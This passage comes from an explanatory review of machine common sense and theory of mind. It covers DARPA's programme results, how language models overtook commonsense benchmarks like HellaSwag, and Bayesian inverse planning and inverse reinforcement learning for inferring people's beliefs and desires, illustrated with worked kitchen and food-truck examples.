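The programme's most visible results came from robots. In June 2022, DARPA announced three experiments in which robots had learned entirely in simulation (DARPA, 2022). At the University of California, Berkeley, a four-legged robot adjusted its walking to changing ground using only its sense of its own body. At Oregon State University, a two-legged robot called Cassie learned to walk on a treadmill for several minutes while carrying loads that shifted or sloshed. Before training, it had fallen over at once. At the University of Utah, a robot hand learned to grasp objects it had never seen and succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods.

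People would call it common sense to slow down on slippery steps, but none of the robots had to work out what a person wanted or believed. Shrobe hoped that combining such robots with commonsense knowledge would produce machines "that humans will want to have as partners", but the experiments covered only physical skills. In DARPA's announcement, the work closest to inferring mental states came from the web-knowledge teams, who were training a system on large collections of video to forecast human actions up to 30 seconds ahead. Even these forecasts don't require a system to reason about people's beliefs. For example, it can learn from enough videos of kitchens that someone who has put the kettle on will probably reach for a mug.

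### Language models overtake the question sets

The web-knowledge targets were out of date almost as soon as DARPA set them. Only one of the five question sets, SWAG, was ready when the call for proposals came out. In SWAG, a system reads the start of a video caption and picks the actual next caption from four options. *SWAG* (2018), which appeared that August, reports 59.2 per cent for the best model and 88 per cent for a group of five people voting. That model had therefore already passed DARPA's year 1 target. Before the programme's planned start date, Google's language model BERT scored over 86 per cent, which was above the year 4 target.

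SWAG's makers doubted that BERT had acquired common sense, and in *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined why it had scored so highly. When they removed the start of each caption and trained and tested BERT on the four possible endings alone, it still scored 74.8 per cent. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. Another language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had evidently learned to spot machine-written text.

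Zellers and colleagues therefore built a harder set, HellaSwag, using a better language model to write the wrong endings. They repeatedly replaced the endings that a classifier could detect, then had people remove any that were plausible. BERT's score fell to 47.3 per cent, while people scored 95.6.

That lead lasted less than two years. In March 2021, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (*UNICORN on RAINBOW*, 2021) trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on six sets of commonsense questions together and then further on individual sets. The resulting model, UNICORN, scored 93.9 per cent on HellaSwag, 87.3 on choosing explanations, 90.1 on physical questions and 83.2 on social ones, all above the 80 per cent that DARPA wanted by year 4. UNICORN could not read images, so it did not attempt the visual question set and did not formally complete the target.

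Turek, the programme's manager, told Communications of the ACM that some teams had met most of the goals on the existing question sets about a year into the programme. Turek credited the rapid improvement of language models, but added, "That doesn't mean that they've learned common sense." In Turek's view, multiple-choice questions reveal less than tasks in which a system has to produce its own answer, but such answers are hard to score in bulk.

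The original plan for this half of the programme was to build a repository of commonsense knowledge. One team, MOWGLI, worked on a knowledge graph, a network of facts that question-answering systems could consult. RPI's *Machine Common Sense (MCS) Multi-modal Open World Grounded Learning and Inference (MOWGLI)* describes the pipelines that fed facts into it. Lourie and colleagues tested whether training on two existing knowledge graphs would help a smaller version of T5. Only its score on the social questions improved, from 73.8 to 75.0 per cent with the better graph, and those questions had been written using that same graph. This does not show that explicit knowledge is useless, because the limited benefit may be partly due to a difference in format, as the graphs hold short statements and the tests ask questions. DARPA's web teams were still building a symbolic knowledge base in 2022,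 although by then it was hard to argue that a machine needed one to pass the tests DARPA had chosen.

It is unclear whether those tests measured common sense. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that for most HellaSwag items, the text of the question made no difference to which answer a model picked. Zellers and colleagues had found much the same weakness in SWAG and built HellaSwag to remove it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether models that score well on such tests also do well elsewhere. They gave 23 open-weight models from six families four well-known commonsense tests, including HellaSwag and the physical and social question sets, and then eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge.

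Scores on the commonsense tests consistently helped to predict performance on two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about physically impossible stories, even after accounting for a model's size and general ability. They predicted poorly whether a model could recognise sarcasm, and the social questions were not noticeably better than the others at predicting performance on social tasks. A high score is therefore some evidence that a model will do better than other models on questions like the one about Sally's basket, but it does not show that the model has a distinct social ability or would answer the question correctly.

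### What is known about the final results

The evaluators had to test the childlike models and report on them every six months, so there is presumably a record of how the models did against the yearly targets, but DARPA does not appear to have published one. Its page on the programme, *MCS*, describes the aims and the two strategies but gives no results.

The closest thing to a public verdict on the programme comes from a talk Moore gave at the University of Southern California in 2024, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Moore billed as a "post-mortem evaluation". According to the published abstract, the talk would discuss weaknesses in current AI that the programme had highlighted, but the abstract names none of them and includes no scores. In April 2025 the journalist John Markoff interviewed Moore for the Human Centered episode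 *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* The episode's summary describes language models as increasingly intelligent but lacking a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without words or further training. That judgement is about AI as a whole and doesn't show how many milestones any team reached.

Later tests of robots give some idea of how hard the toddler targets were. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested five general-purpose robot control systems in simulated homes, on eight tasks based partly on the work of Baillargeon and Jean Piaget. No system succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task. In the test of object permanence, the robot sees a ball under one of two raised mugs, the mugs drop, and the robot has to lift the mug that hides the ball. The best systems succeeded in 0.3 per cent of trials.

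Guru and colleagues say the systems failed because they could not use what they had seen earlier. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a robot that lifted a mug at random would be right half the time, so these robots must usually have failed to lift either mug. None of them came from DARPA's programme, and a system could fail this test and still register surprise when a hidden ball vanishes. But the year 4 targets included solving problems as well as predicting events, and these robots were not close to solving a problem with a ball and two mugs, even with no other person involved.

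## How can a machine work out beliefs and desires from what a person does?

Inverse planning is the best-developed way to infer what a person wants and believes from what she does. Ordinary planning starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. For example, if Ana wants tea and thinks her mug is in the cupboard, she should walk to the cupboard. A robot that sees only the walk can use inverse planning to infer the beliefs and desires that would make it a sensible plan.

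*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring beliefs and desires from actions to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and a visual system has to recover the scene from the image. Different scenes can produce the same image, and different beliefs and desires can produce the same action, so an observer can't be certain of the answer in either case and has to work with probabilities.

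### The forward model and Bayes' rule

Inverse planning needs a forward model, which gives the probability of each action for someone with a particular belief and a particular desire. It also needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each belief and desire was before the person did anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

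Here b is a belief, d is a desire, a is the action the observer saw, and the vertical bar means "given". P(b, d) is the prior. P(a | b, d) comes from the forward model and is the probability that someone with that belief and desire would take that action. P(b, d | a) is the probability of the belief and desire after the observer sees the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the product on the right for every combination of belief and desire, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.

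The forward model has to allow for mistakes. If the robot assumed that Ana always takes the best route, one wrong turn would rule out the true explanation for good. Most researchers instead assume noisy rationality: people choose better actions more often, but not always. The usual rule is:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

U(a) is the utility of action a, meaning how good the person expects its outcome to be, minus the effort of getting there, so it depends on what she wants and believes. The exponential function, exp, turns every utility into a positive number, and higher utilities into larger ones. The number β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better action. She chooses at random when β is 0 and comes closer to always taking the best action as β grows. If Ana has two routes and one is better by one unit of utility, she takes the better one nine times out of ten when β is about 2.2. Doubling β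 raises that to almost 99 times out of 100.

### Ana's walk in numbers

Suppose the robot knows that the mug is on the drying rack. When Ana comes in, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting tea, which requires the mug, and 0.4 to her wanting a snack from the cupboard. Whatever she wants, she takes the better route with probability 0.9. The robot also assumes that what she wants is independent of where she thinks the mug is, so it can multiply the two priors.

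If Ana was out when her flatmate moved the mug, the robot gives a probability of 0.9 that she believes it is in the cupboard and 0.1 that she has guessed where it went. If she saw the move, the robot gives 0.9 that she believes the mug is in its new place and 0.1 that she believes it is in the cupboard, because she may have forgotten the move or may think someone has put the mug back. In both cases, she then walks to the cupboard. Each product below multiplies the probability of the desire, the probability of the belief, and the probability that someone with both would walk to the cupboard.

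| Ana wants | She believes the mug is | If she missed the move | If she saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | in the cupboard | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| tea | on the rack | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 |
| a snack | in the cupboard | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036 |
| a snack | on the rack | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 |
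| Total | | 0.852 | 0.468 |
| Probability that she wants tea | | 0.492 ÷ 0.852 ≈ 0.58 | 0.108 ÷ 0.468 ≈ 0.23 |

The robot cannot infer what Ana wants from what she does without considering what she believes. If she didn't see the tea being moved, she would probably go to the cupboard for either tea or a snack, so the robot learns almost nothing about which she wants by watching her walk there. If she saw the tea being moved and still walks to the cupboard, she probably doesn't want tea.

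A robot with no record of her beliefs would assume that she knows the mug is on the rack. Its products would be 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for tea and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a snack, so it would put the probability of tea at 0.14 whether or not she saw the move. That estimate is roughly right if she saw it, but if she missed it, the robot will be far too confident that she doesn't want her mug.

The same products also give probabilities for what Ana believes. If she missed the move, the probability that she thinks the mug is in the cupboard rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If she saw it, the probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.19, because wanting a snack explains her walk well enough.

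The robot can keep updating its estimates as Ana acts. Suppose she missed the move, opens the cupboard and sees no mug. If she wants tea, the rack is now the better place to go, and if she wants a snack, she should stay where she is. The probability that she turns to the rack is 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1, or about 0.56. If she does turn, the probability that she wants tea rises from 0.58 to 0.92.

Belief and desire are separate quantities in the calculation, so a robot can also change one and rerun the forward model to predict what Ana would do. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, count this ability among the method's main strengths.

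### Do people judge actions this way?

Baker and colleagues proposed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand one another, and tested it by comparing its probabilities with people's judgements. To keep the calculation manageable, they left out beliefs and assumed that the agent could see everything. Gergely's team had done much the same to explain infants' responses to jumping balls.

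In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. The film paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall in the middle had a gap. When the alien walked round the wall instead of through the gap, viewers thought it was probably not heading for the goal that the gap led to. They rated the other goal on that side of the wall nearly twice as likely, even when the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well.

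The team compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning. The alien had a single fixed goal in one, a goal that could change along the way in another, and a possible stop before the final goal in the third. The team also tested a simple rule of thumb, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. Across 99 clips, the changing-goal version had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The rule of thumb reached 0.96. The two make the same prediction on most paths, so the high correlations are weak evidence about which is right. The clips with a gap are more informative. The rule of thumb failed on these because it ignored the route the alien had already taken.

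Two further experiments separated the theories better. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the alien's whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal version again correlated best with people's judgments, at 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the rule of thumb and less than 0.6 for the other two. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach the same place from different starting points, sometimes by a detour, and then predicted its path from a new start. If every path detoured through the same square, people expected the next one to do so too. The version with a stop along the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with only 0.54 for the changing-goal version and the rule of thumb.

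No single version performed best in all three experiments. The results are good evidence that people expect others to move efficiently and use that expectation to judge their goals. They are weaker evidence about which goals people consider, because the researchers supplied the possible goals and different tasks needed different kinds.

### The food-truck study

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested this most fully, using an agent that could not see all of its surroundings.

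A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it in the far spot. The Mexican truck is not in the scene, so an observer who considers only the objects present will miss this explanation.

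The team's model calculates such judgements by extending the kitchen formula to include what the student sees. For a single step, it is:

P(beliefs, desires, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The last factor is the prior. P(view | situation) describes what the student can see from where he stands. P(new belief | view, old belief) describes how he revises his beliefs in response, and the model assumes he follows Bayes' rule. P(action | new belief, desires) is noisy rationality again, with a small penalty for every step he takes. The model represents his desires as a number for each truck, measuring how much he would enjoy eating there.

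Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his original belief about the far spot. The researchers analysed 73 of their 78 scenarios, leaving out those in which the student's behaviour did not fit any rational plan. They also tested models with parts missing. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are. Another assumed that walking takes no effort. A third left out mental states and predicted people's ratings from the direction the student moved.

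In a second experiment, the observers knew which food the student preferred and had to infer from the student's search where three food carts stood. The table gives each model's correlation with human judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | –0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
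| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs made the model worse at predicting desires too, as it did for the robot in Ana's kitchen. The hidden-cart task is also a good test because it never mentions mental states. To locate the carts, observers have to consider what the student must have seen to make him turn round, and the full model predicted their answers well.

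The evidence for beliefs in the first experiment is weaker, since the model based on movement predicted people's ratings of the student's beliefs about as well as the full model did. The movement model used five weights that the researchers had fitted to those ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters instead of varying with the scene. But the full model's correlation with the ratings does not by itself show that people were thinking about the student's beliefs.

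The 0.91 for desires mostly reflects agreement about broad differences between situations. The 73 scenarios were variations on seven basic situations, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. The model ranked these seven much as people did. Within a situation, people's ratings of desires hardly changed when the layout did, and the model's predictions had almost no relation to them. The model captured the main inferences people make, but the study gives little evidence that it captured finer distinctions about desires.

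### What effort says about desire

The failure of the model in which walking is free fits a more general idea about how people judge others. In 2016 Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum set it out as the naive utility calculus. "Naive" here means that people do it without training. They assume that others weigh the reward of an outcome against the cost of getting it, and choose whatever leaves the most:

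U(a) = R(a) – C(a)

R(a) is how much the person values what action a will bring, and C(a) is the effort, time or risk that a involves. The naive utility calculus defines a person's utilities in terms of R and C, and noisy rationality describes how the person turns those utilities into choices.

Suppose Ana has a white mug in front of her and a blue one on a high shelf, and she fetches a stepladder to get the blue one. If she chose the better option, R(blue) – C(ladder) must be greater than R(white) – C(reaching out). She must therefore like the blue mug more than the white one, and by more than the extra effort of using the ladder. If she takes the white mug instead, the robot learns less, because she may prefer it, or she may prefer the blue one but not enough to fetch a ladder. A choice is stronger evidence of what someone likes when it takes more effort. The ten-month-olds seemed to make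 this kind of inference when they expected a character to choose the target it had jumped a higher wall to reach.

Inaction is harder to interpret than effort, because people differ both in how difficult they find an action and in how much they want its result. If Ana leaves the blue mug where it is, she might not care for it or she might have a bad knee. The robot can separate these explanations by watching her in other situations. If she also avoids the ladder when she needs flour for a cake she plainly wants to bake, a bad knee becomes a more likely explanation. Her beliefs matter too, because she acts on how difficult she expects the task to be. If she stays put because she thinks the ladder is in the cellar, the robot can infer little about how much she wants the mug.

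### Why exact inference becomes expensive

The kitchen calculation took four products, but realistic problems need far more. If ten objects could each be in any of five places, there would be almost ten million arrangements, and Ana's belief would assign a probability to each. The observer also has to compute P(a | b, d) for each combination of belief and desire by solving a planning problem to find what a sensible person would do. Baker and colleagues note that perfect planning with incomplete knowledge is computationally intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

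*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), partly funded by DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, describes a way to reduce the computation spent on planning. Many earlier systems worked out the best action in every situation for every possible goal before looking at what the person did. People instead plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again when they reach the end of their plan or something surprises them. An observer that assumes the person plans this way doesn't have to plan for every situation either.

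In one model, a person searches for a plan up to a randomly chosen limit, follows the most promising partial plan found, and then searches again. The observer starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the person moves, the observer gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move and less to the others. It occasionally drops unlikely hypotheses and tries out new goals or plans. It extends a plan only when the person reaches its end, so most steps need little computation.

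Allowing for limited planning also changes how the observer interprets mistakes. In one test, an agent in a maze collects single-use keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. It wants the blue gem, which requires two more keys from another part of the maze, but it uses its only key on the first door in the way. It can then no longer succeed. The observer still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because an agent that didn't think far enough ahead would make this mistake. The older noisy-rationality method treats mistakes as slips in single actions and has more trouble with mistaken plans. In another maze, where the agent went back for a key it had forgotten, this method kept favouring the wrong gem because it treated the agent's return as random steps.

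The new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people on ten paths through such mazes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The older method's correlation was 0.51. The sample is very small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a pilot study.

The new method needed much less computation. In the maze with keys, the older method took almost an hour to prepare and then guessed no better than chance among the three gems. The new one took about three seconds and was right 74 per cent of the time after seeing three-quarters of the path. In a simulated computer break-in with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, the new method was right 87 per cent of the time after three-quarters of the path, while the older one was right 5 per cent of the time, again no better than chance. The older method was faster in a small taxi problem with only 125 states.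 It was less accurate than the new one for the first half of the path but more accurate after three-quarters of it, at 92 per cent against 67, so planning ahead for every goal can still be useful when the problem is small.

Most of the test paths came from simulated agents that planned the way the observer assumed, which favours the new method. It also did fairly well on paths produced by five people, with 79 per cent correct in the maze and 73 per cent in a word-building puzzle. However, the method infers only goals and plans, not beliefs. Its simulated people know where everything is, so it could explain Ana's trip to the cupboard only as poor planning or a different goal.

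### Using a language model to supply the possibilities

Even a fast inverse planner needs someone to describe the problem. Researchers had to list the gems, trucks and parking spots, and decide in advance whether beliefs mattered. Nobody has made such a list for an unfamiliar kitchen. Doering and colleagues identify this reliance on hand-written assumptions as the method's main weakness. When the assumptions hold, few methods do better. In their own simulation, where pedestrians took nearly the shortest path to one of 24 places, they used a Bayesian inverse planner to estimate the best performance they could expect from the neural networks they were testing.

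*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a probabilistic model of a person's mind. Given a story and a question about someone's mental state, the language model first picks out what happened and who did what. It then proposes the few mental variables that seem necessary, such as a goal or a belief, and a handful of possible values for each. Next it estimates the probabilities that link them, for example how likely Ana is to walk to the cupboard if she wants tea and thinks the mug is there. Finally, the system combines these estimates by Bayes' rule, as in the kitchen example.

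AutoToM also checks whether its description of the problem is good enough. It scores each description by how certain the resulting answer is, minus a small penalty for each mental variable. If the score is too low, it adds another variable or looks further back in the story. In one example, a florist sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. The first description leaves out her action and gives a probability of 0.5. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal, which suggest that she thinks the roses are fresh, because someone making a bouquet for a customer is unlikely to use roses she knows are ruined.

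Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, it averaged 80.9 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o answering directly. Both used the same language model, so the gain must come from AutoToM's method. The gain was largest on long scenes that combined text and video, where the score rose from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent, and smallest on a set of open-ended stories, where it rose from 82.4 to 86.9 per cent. A version for which people had specified the variables averaged 82.7 per cent, so automating that step lowered the average by less than two points.

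Language models trained to reason at length before answering have since narrowed the gap with AutoToM. One such model, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 73.9 per cent to AutoToM's 82.4, according to Paper Notes' *AutoToM*, an online summary of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

AutoToM has the structure of inverse planning but, unlike the earlier models, does not necessarily do any planning. In the food-truck study, the probability of an action came from a planner, which worked out how far the student would have to walk and what he could see on the way. AutoToM instead uses a language model to estimate that probability, and Zhang and colleagues report that the estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

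AutoToM's stopping rule also has a weakness. In the kitchen example, suppose Ana didn't see the mug being moved, but the language model's first description leaves out her beliefs and assumes she knows where it is. AutoToM then infers that she wants a snack, with a probability of 0.86. Adding her belief gives the better answer, tea, but with a probability of only 0.58, so that description gets a lower score. AutoToM could therefore stop at the wrong description because its answer is more certain. Whether this happens depends on whether the language model includes belief from the start, and Zhang and colleagues list failing to notice that a variable matters among the system's known errors.

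More recent systems keep the idea of weighing several interpretations but add more psychology. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) describes one that typically keeps up to three readings of how a person sees an event. For each reading, it scores 40 aspects of the person's mental state and predicts what the person would do. It then combines the predictions, weighted by how likely each reading is. After seeing what the person actually does, it adjusts how much weight each reading gets when it interprets later events. On 1,420 questions about how people's beliefs, emotions and intentions change over time, the system answered 96.5 per cent correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best of the four general-purpose language models tested. But Wang and Tong set by hand, in advance, how much each ingredient contributes to a mental state and how quickly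 old feelings fade, so the model would not fit someone whose moods pass unusually fast.

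## Can behaviour alone settle what someone believes and wants?

Behaviour alone cannot settle what someone believes and wants. An observer must also assume how people turn beliefs and desires into actions. Inverse planning, for example, assumes that people act rationally with some noise, and it needs priors over their beliefs and desires. Watching for longer can make the priors matter less, but the observer still needs some assumptions.

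### One action, several explanations

When Ana walks to the cupboard, an observer can explain it in at least two ways:

- She wants tea and believes her mug is in the cupboard.
- She wants a snack and believes her mug is on the rack.

Any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, as Doering and colleagues point out. More behaviour often narrows the choice.

The competing desires can even be opposites. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, and with the shared cards on the table she loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the hand, so they compare cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she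 may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. Alice is rational on both readings, although what is good for one goal is exactly as bad for the other. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would help, but the observer would still be assuming that she plays sensibly.

### Known beliefs, unknown rewards

Even if an observer knows what Ana believes and knows that she always chooses the best action, her behaviour doesn't settle what her goals are. A reward function gives a number for how much someone values each action in each situation, and inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer that function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given way of behaving optimal. These always include a useless one in which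 Ana values nothing, so no action is better than any other and whatever she does is optimal.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares this research with similar work in economics, give a whole family of less trivial alternatives:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) – h(s)

Here r(s, a) is the true reward for action a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all situations that might follow. The number γ (gamma) is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Whatever value of h the observer chooses for each situation, the new function r′ will lead to the same behaviour as r.

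For example, let γ be 0.9, and let h be 4 for the kitchen and 0 for everywhere else. Under r′, Ana gets an extra 3.6 for walking from the hall into the kitchen, loses 0.4 for each further step she spends there, and loses 4 when she leaves. After discounting, these changes cancel out whether she stays or leaves, so her best plan is the same as before.

The two functions lead to different predictions when the surroundings change. If someone locks the kitchen door, trying the door no longer gets Ana into the kitchen, but she still receives 3.6 for trying under r′, and no later loss cancels it. An observer who relied on r′ could expect her to try the handle over and over.

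Economists often remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the value of one action in every situation. For example, researchers studying how people read serial fiction set the value of giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if that assumption is wrong, the model can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when something changes. A better solution is to watch the same person in a second environment, where actions have different consequences. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant.

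Everything so far assumes that Ana's beliefs are known. If they aren't, there are far more unknowns than her choices can determine. With five situations and three possible actions in each, her choices give ten independent probabilities, but by Rawat and Rust's formula there are 86 unknowns, 75 of which are beliefs about where each action leads. Economists commonly deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. That may be reasonable for someone who makes the same choice every week, but it rules out the false belief that makes Ana go to the cupboard.

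### If the person may be irrational

So far Ana has always chosen well, given what she believes. But real people make systematic mistakes, and an observer does not know in advance how rational a particular person is. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this creates a further ambiguity, which remains no matter how many environments the observer sees the person act in.

They split a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, and it includes all her habits and biases. They then give the observer the best possible evidence, a complete and correct account of what the person would do in every situation. Even so, every reward function remains possible, because for any goals at all there is some planner that turns them into the observed behaviour. All the people in this table act identically:

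| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Tea, and the other things she seems to want | Sensibly, with a few human biases |
| The opposite of all those things | She always does what a sensible person with the opposite goals would do |
| Nothing | She acts as she does whatever she wants |
| To perform each action that she in fact performs | She takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment |

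A helper that picks the wrong row could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if nothing is known about the planner, any course of action the helper takes will, for some possible set of goals, fall short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no such program can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The explanations in the last two rows of the table come close to that minimum because they add only a few lines of code to that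 description. The explanation that gives the person opposite goals is about as simple as the sensible one, because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

The realistic explanation in the top row is probably longer because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, though this depends on which programming language is used to measure length. But the problem of opposite goals would remain even if the realistic explanation were the shortest, because its mirror image would be only a few symbols longer.

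It is implausible that Ana hates tea and is perfectly perverse, but less extreme versions of the problem are common. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. But the student might instead have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so it gives no reason to prefer the first explanation.

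### Charity in interpretation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had already raised a similar problem about language. He imagined a translator who has to learn an unknown language just by watching its speakers and their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his conclusion that no translation would be uniquely correct. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts one of his examples, a Japanese phrase for "five oxen" that fits two accounts of its grammar. Quine thought neither account was right or wrong, because he held that there is nothing more to meaning than what people are disposed to say. Armstrong and Mindermann, in contrast, assume that a person has real goals, which an observer can get wrong, and their worry about harmful help makes sense only on that assumption.

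Quine's student Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter has to assume to begin understanding a speaker. A speaker accepts a sentence as true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so the interpreter cannot work out either without the other. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, which is assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and rational, and correspondence, which is assuming that she is mostly right about the world. Davidson thought interpretation required charity, because if someone seemed wrong about almost everything, an interpreter would have no grounds for saying what her beliefs were about.

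Charity rules out the perverse reading of Ana, on which she fails at everything she wants. It does not help with Alice, who is rational and reasonably well informed on both readings. Charity also has to allow for Ana's mistake about the mug. Dennett's rule does, because it attributes to her the beliefs that her experience supports.

### Assuming or learning how people go wrong

An observer who knows which mistakes a person tends to make can correct for them. The mistakes can even reveal what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away no matter which reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals their preference.

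The correction works only if the observer assumes the right mistake. Suppose an assistant wrongly assumes that the late student overvalues immediate pleasures. It might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues joke that it might then delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

They therefore tried to learn people's errors from data. They simulated twelve people moving around small grid worlds to reach rewards. Some chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also made random mistakes. A neural network was trained on 7,000 examples with known goals to learn how each simulated person planned, then used to infer the goals in 1,000 new examples. Another version was trained without any known goals. It started by modelling people as perfect planners,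 then adjusted both that model and its estimates of their goals together.

To score each method, the team measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

| How the system modelled the person | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the errors from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
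| Learned errors and goals together, starting from perfect choices | 86.4% |
| Learned errors and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without a starting assumption of rationality, the system learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their actions better than the other methods did. For the simulated person who chose perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new layouts, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started by assuming perfect choices.

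Shah and colleagues were cautious about the better results too, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the person chose perfectly, an exact planner collected 98.1 per cent of the reward, and the network that had learned from known goals collected 86.9 per cent. But the exact planner's score fell to 8.7 per cent when the same person made random mistakes.

Learning from known goals also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in different tasks, but someone who plans dinner well may be bad at estimating how long a paper will take to write. And someone has to know the goals in the training tasks, so a person has already interpreted the behaviour in them.

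### When the goal is known

Some activities have goals that hardly anyone would dispute, and researchers can use these activities to work out what people believe. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that the server wants to win the game. By also restricting what servers might believe, the researchers could infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning.

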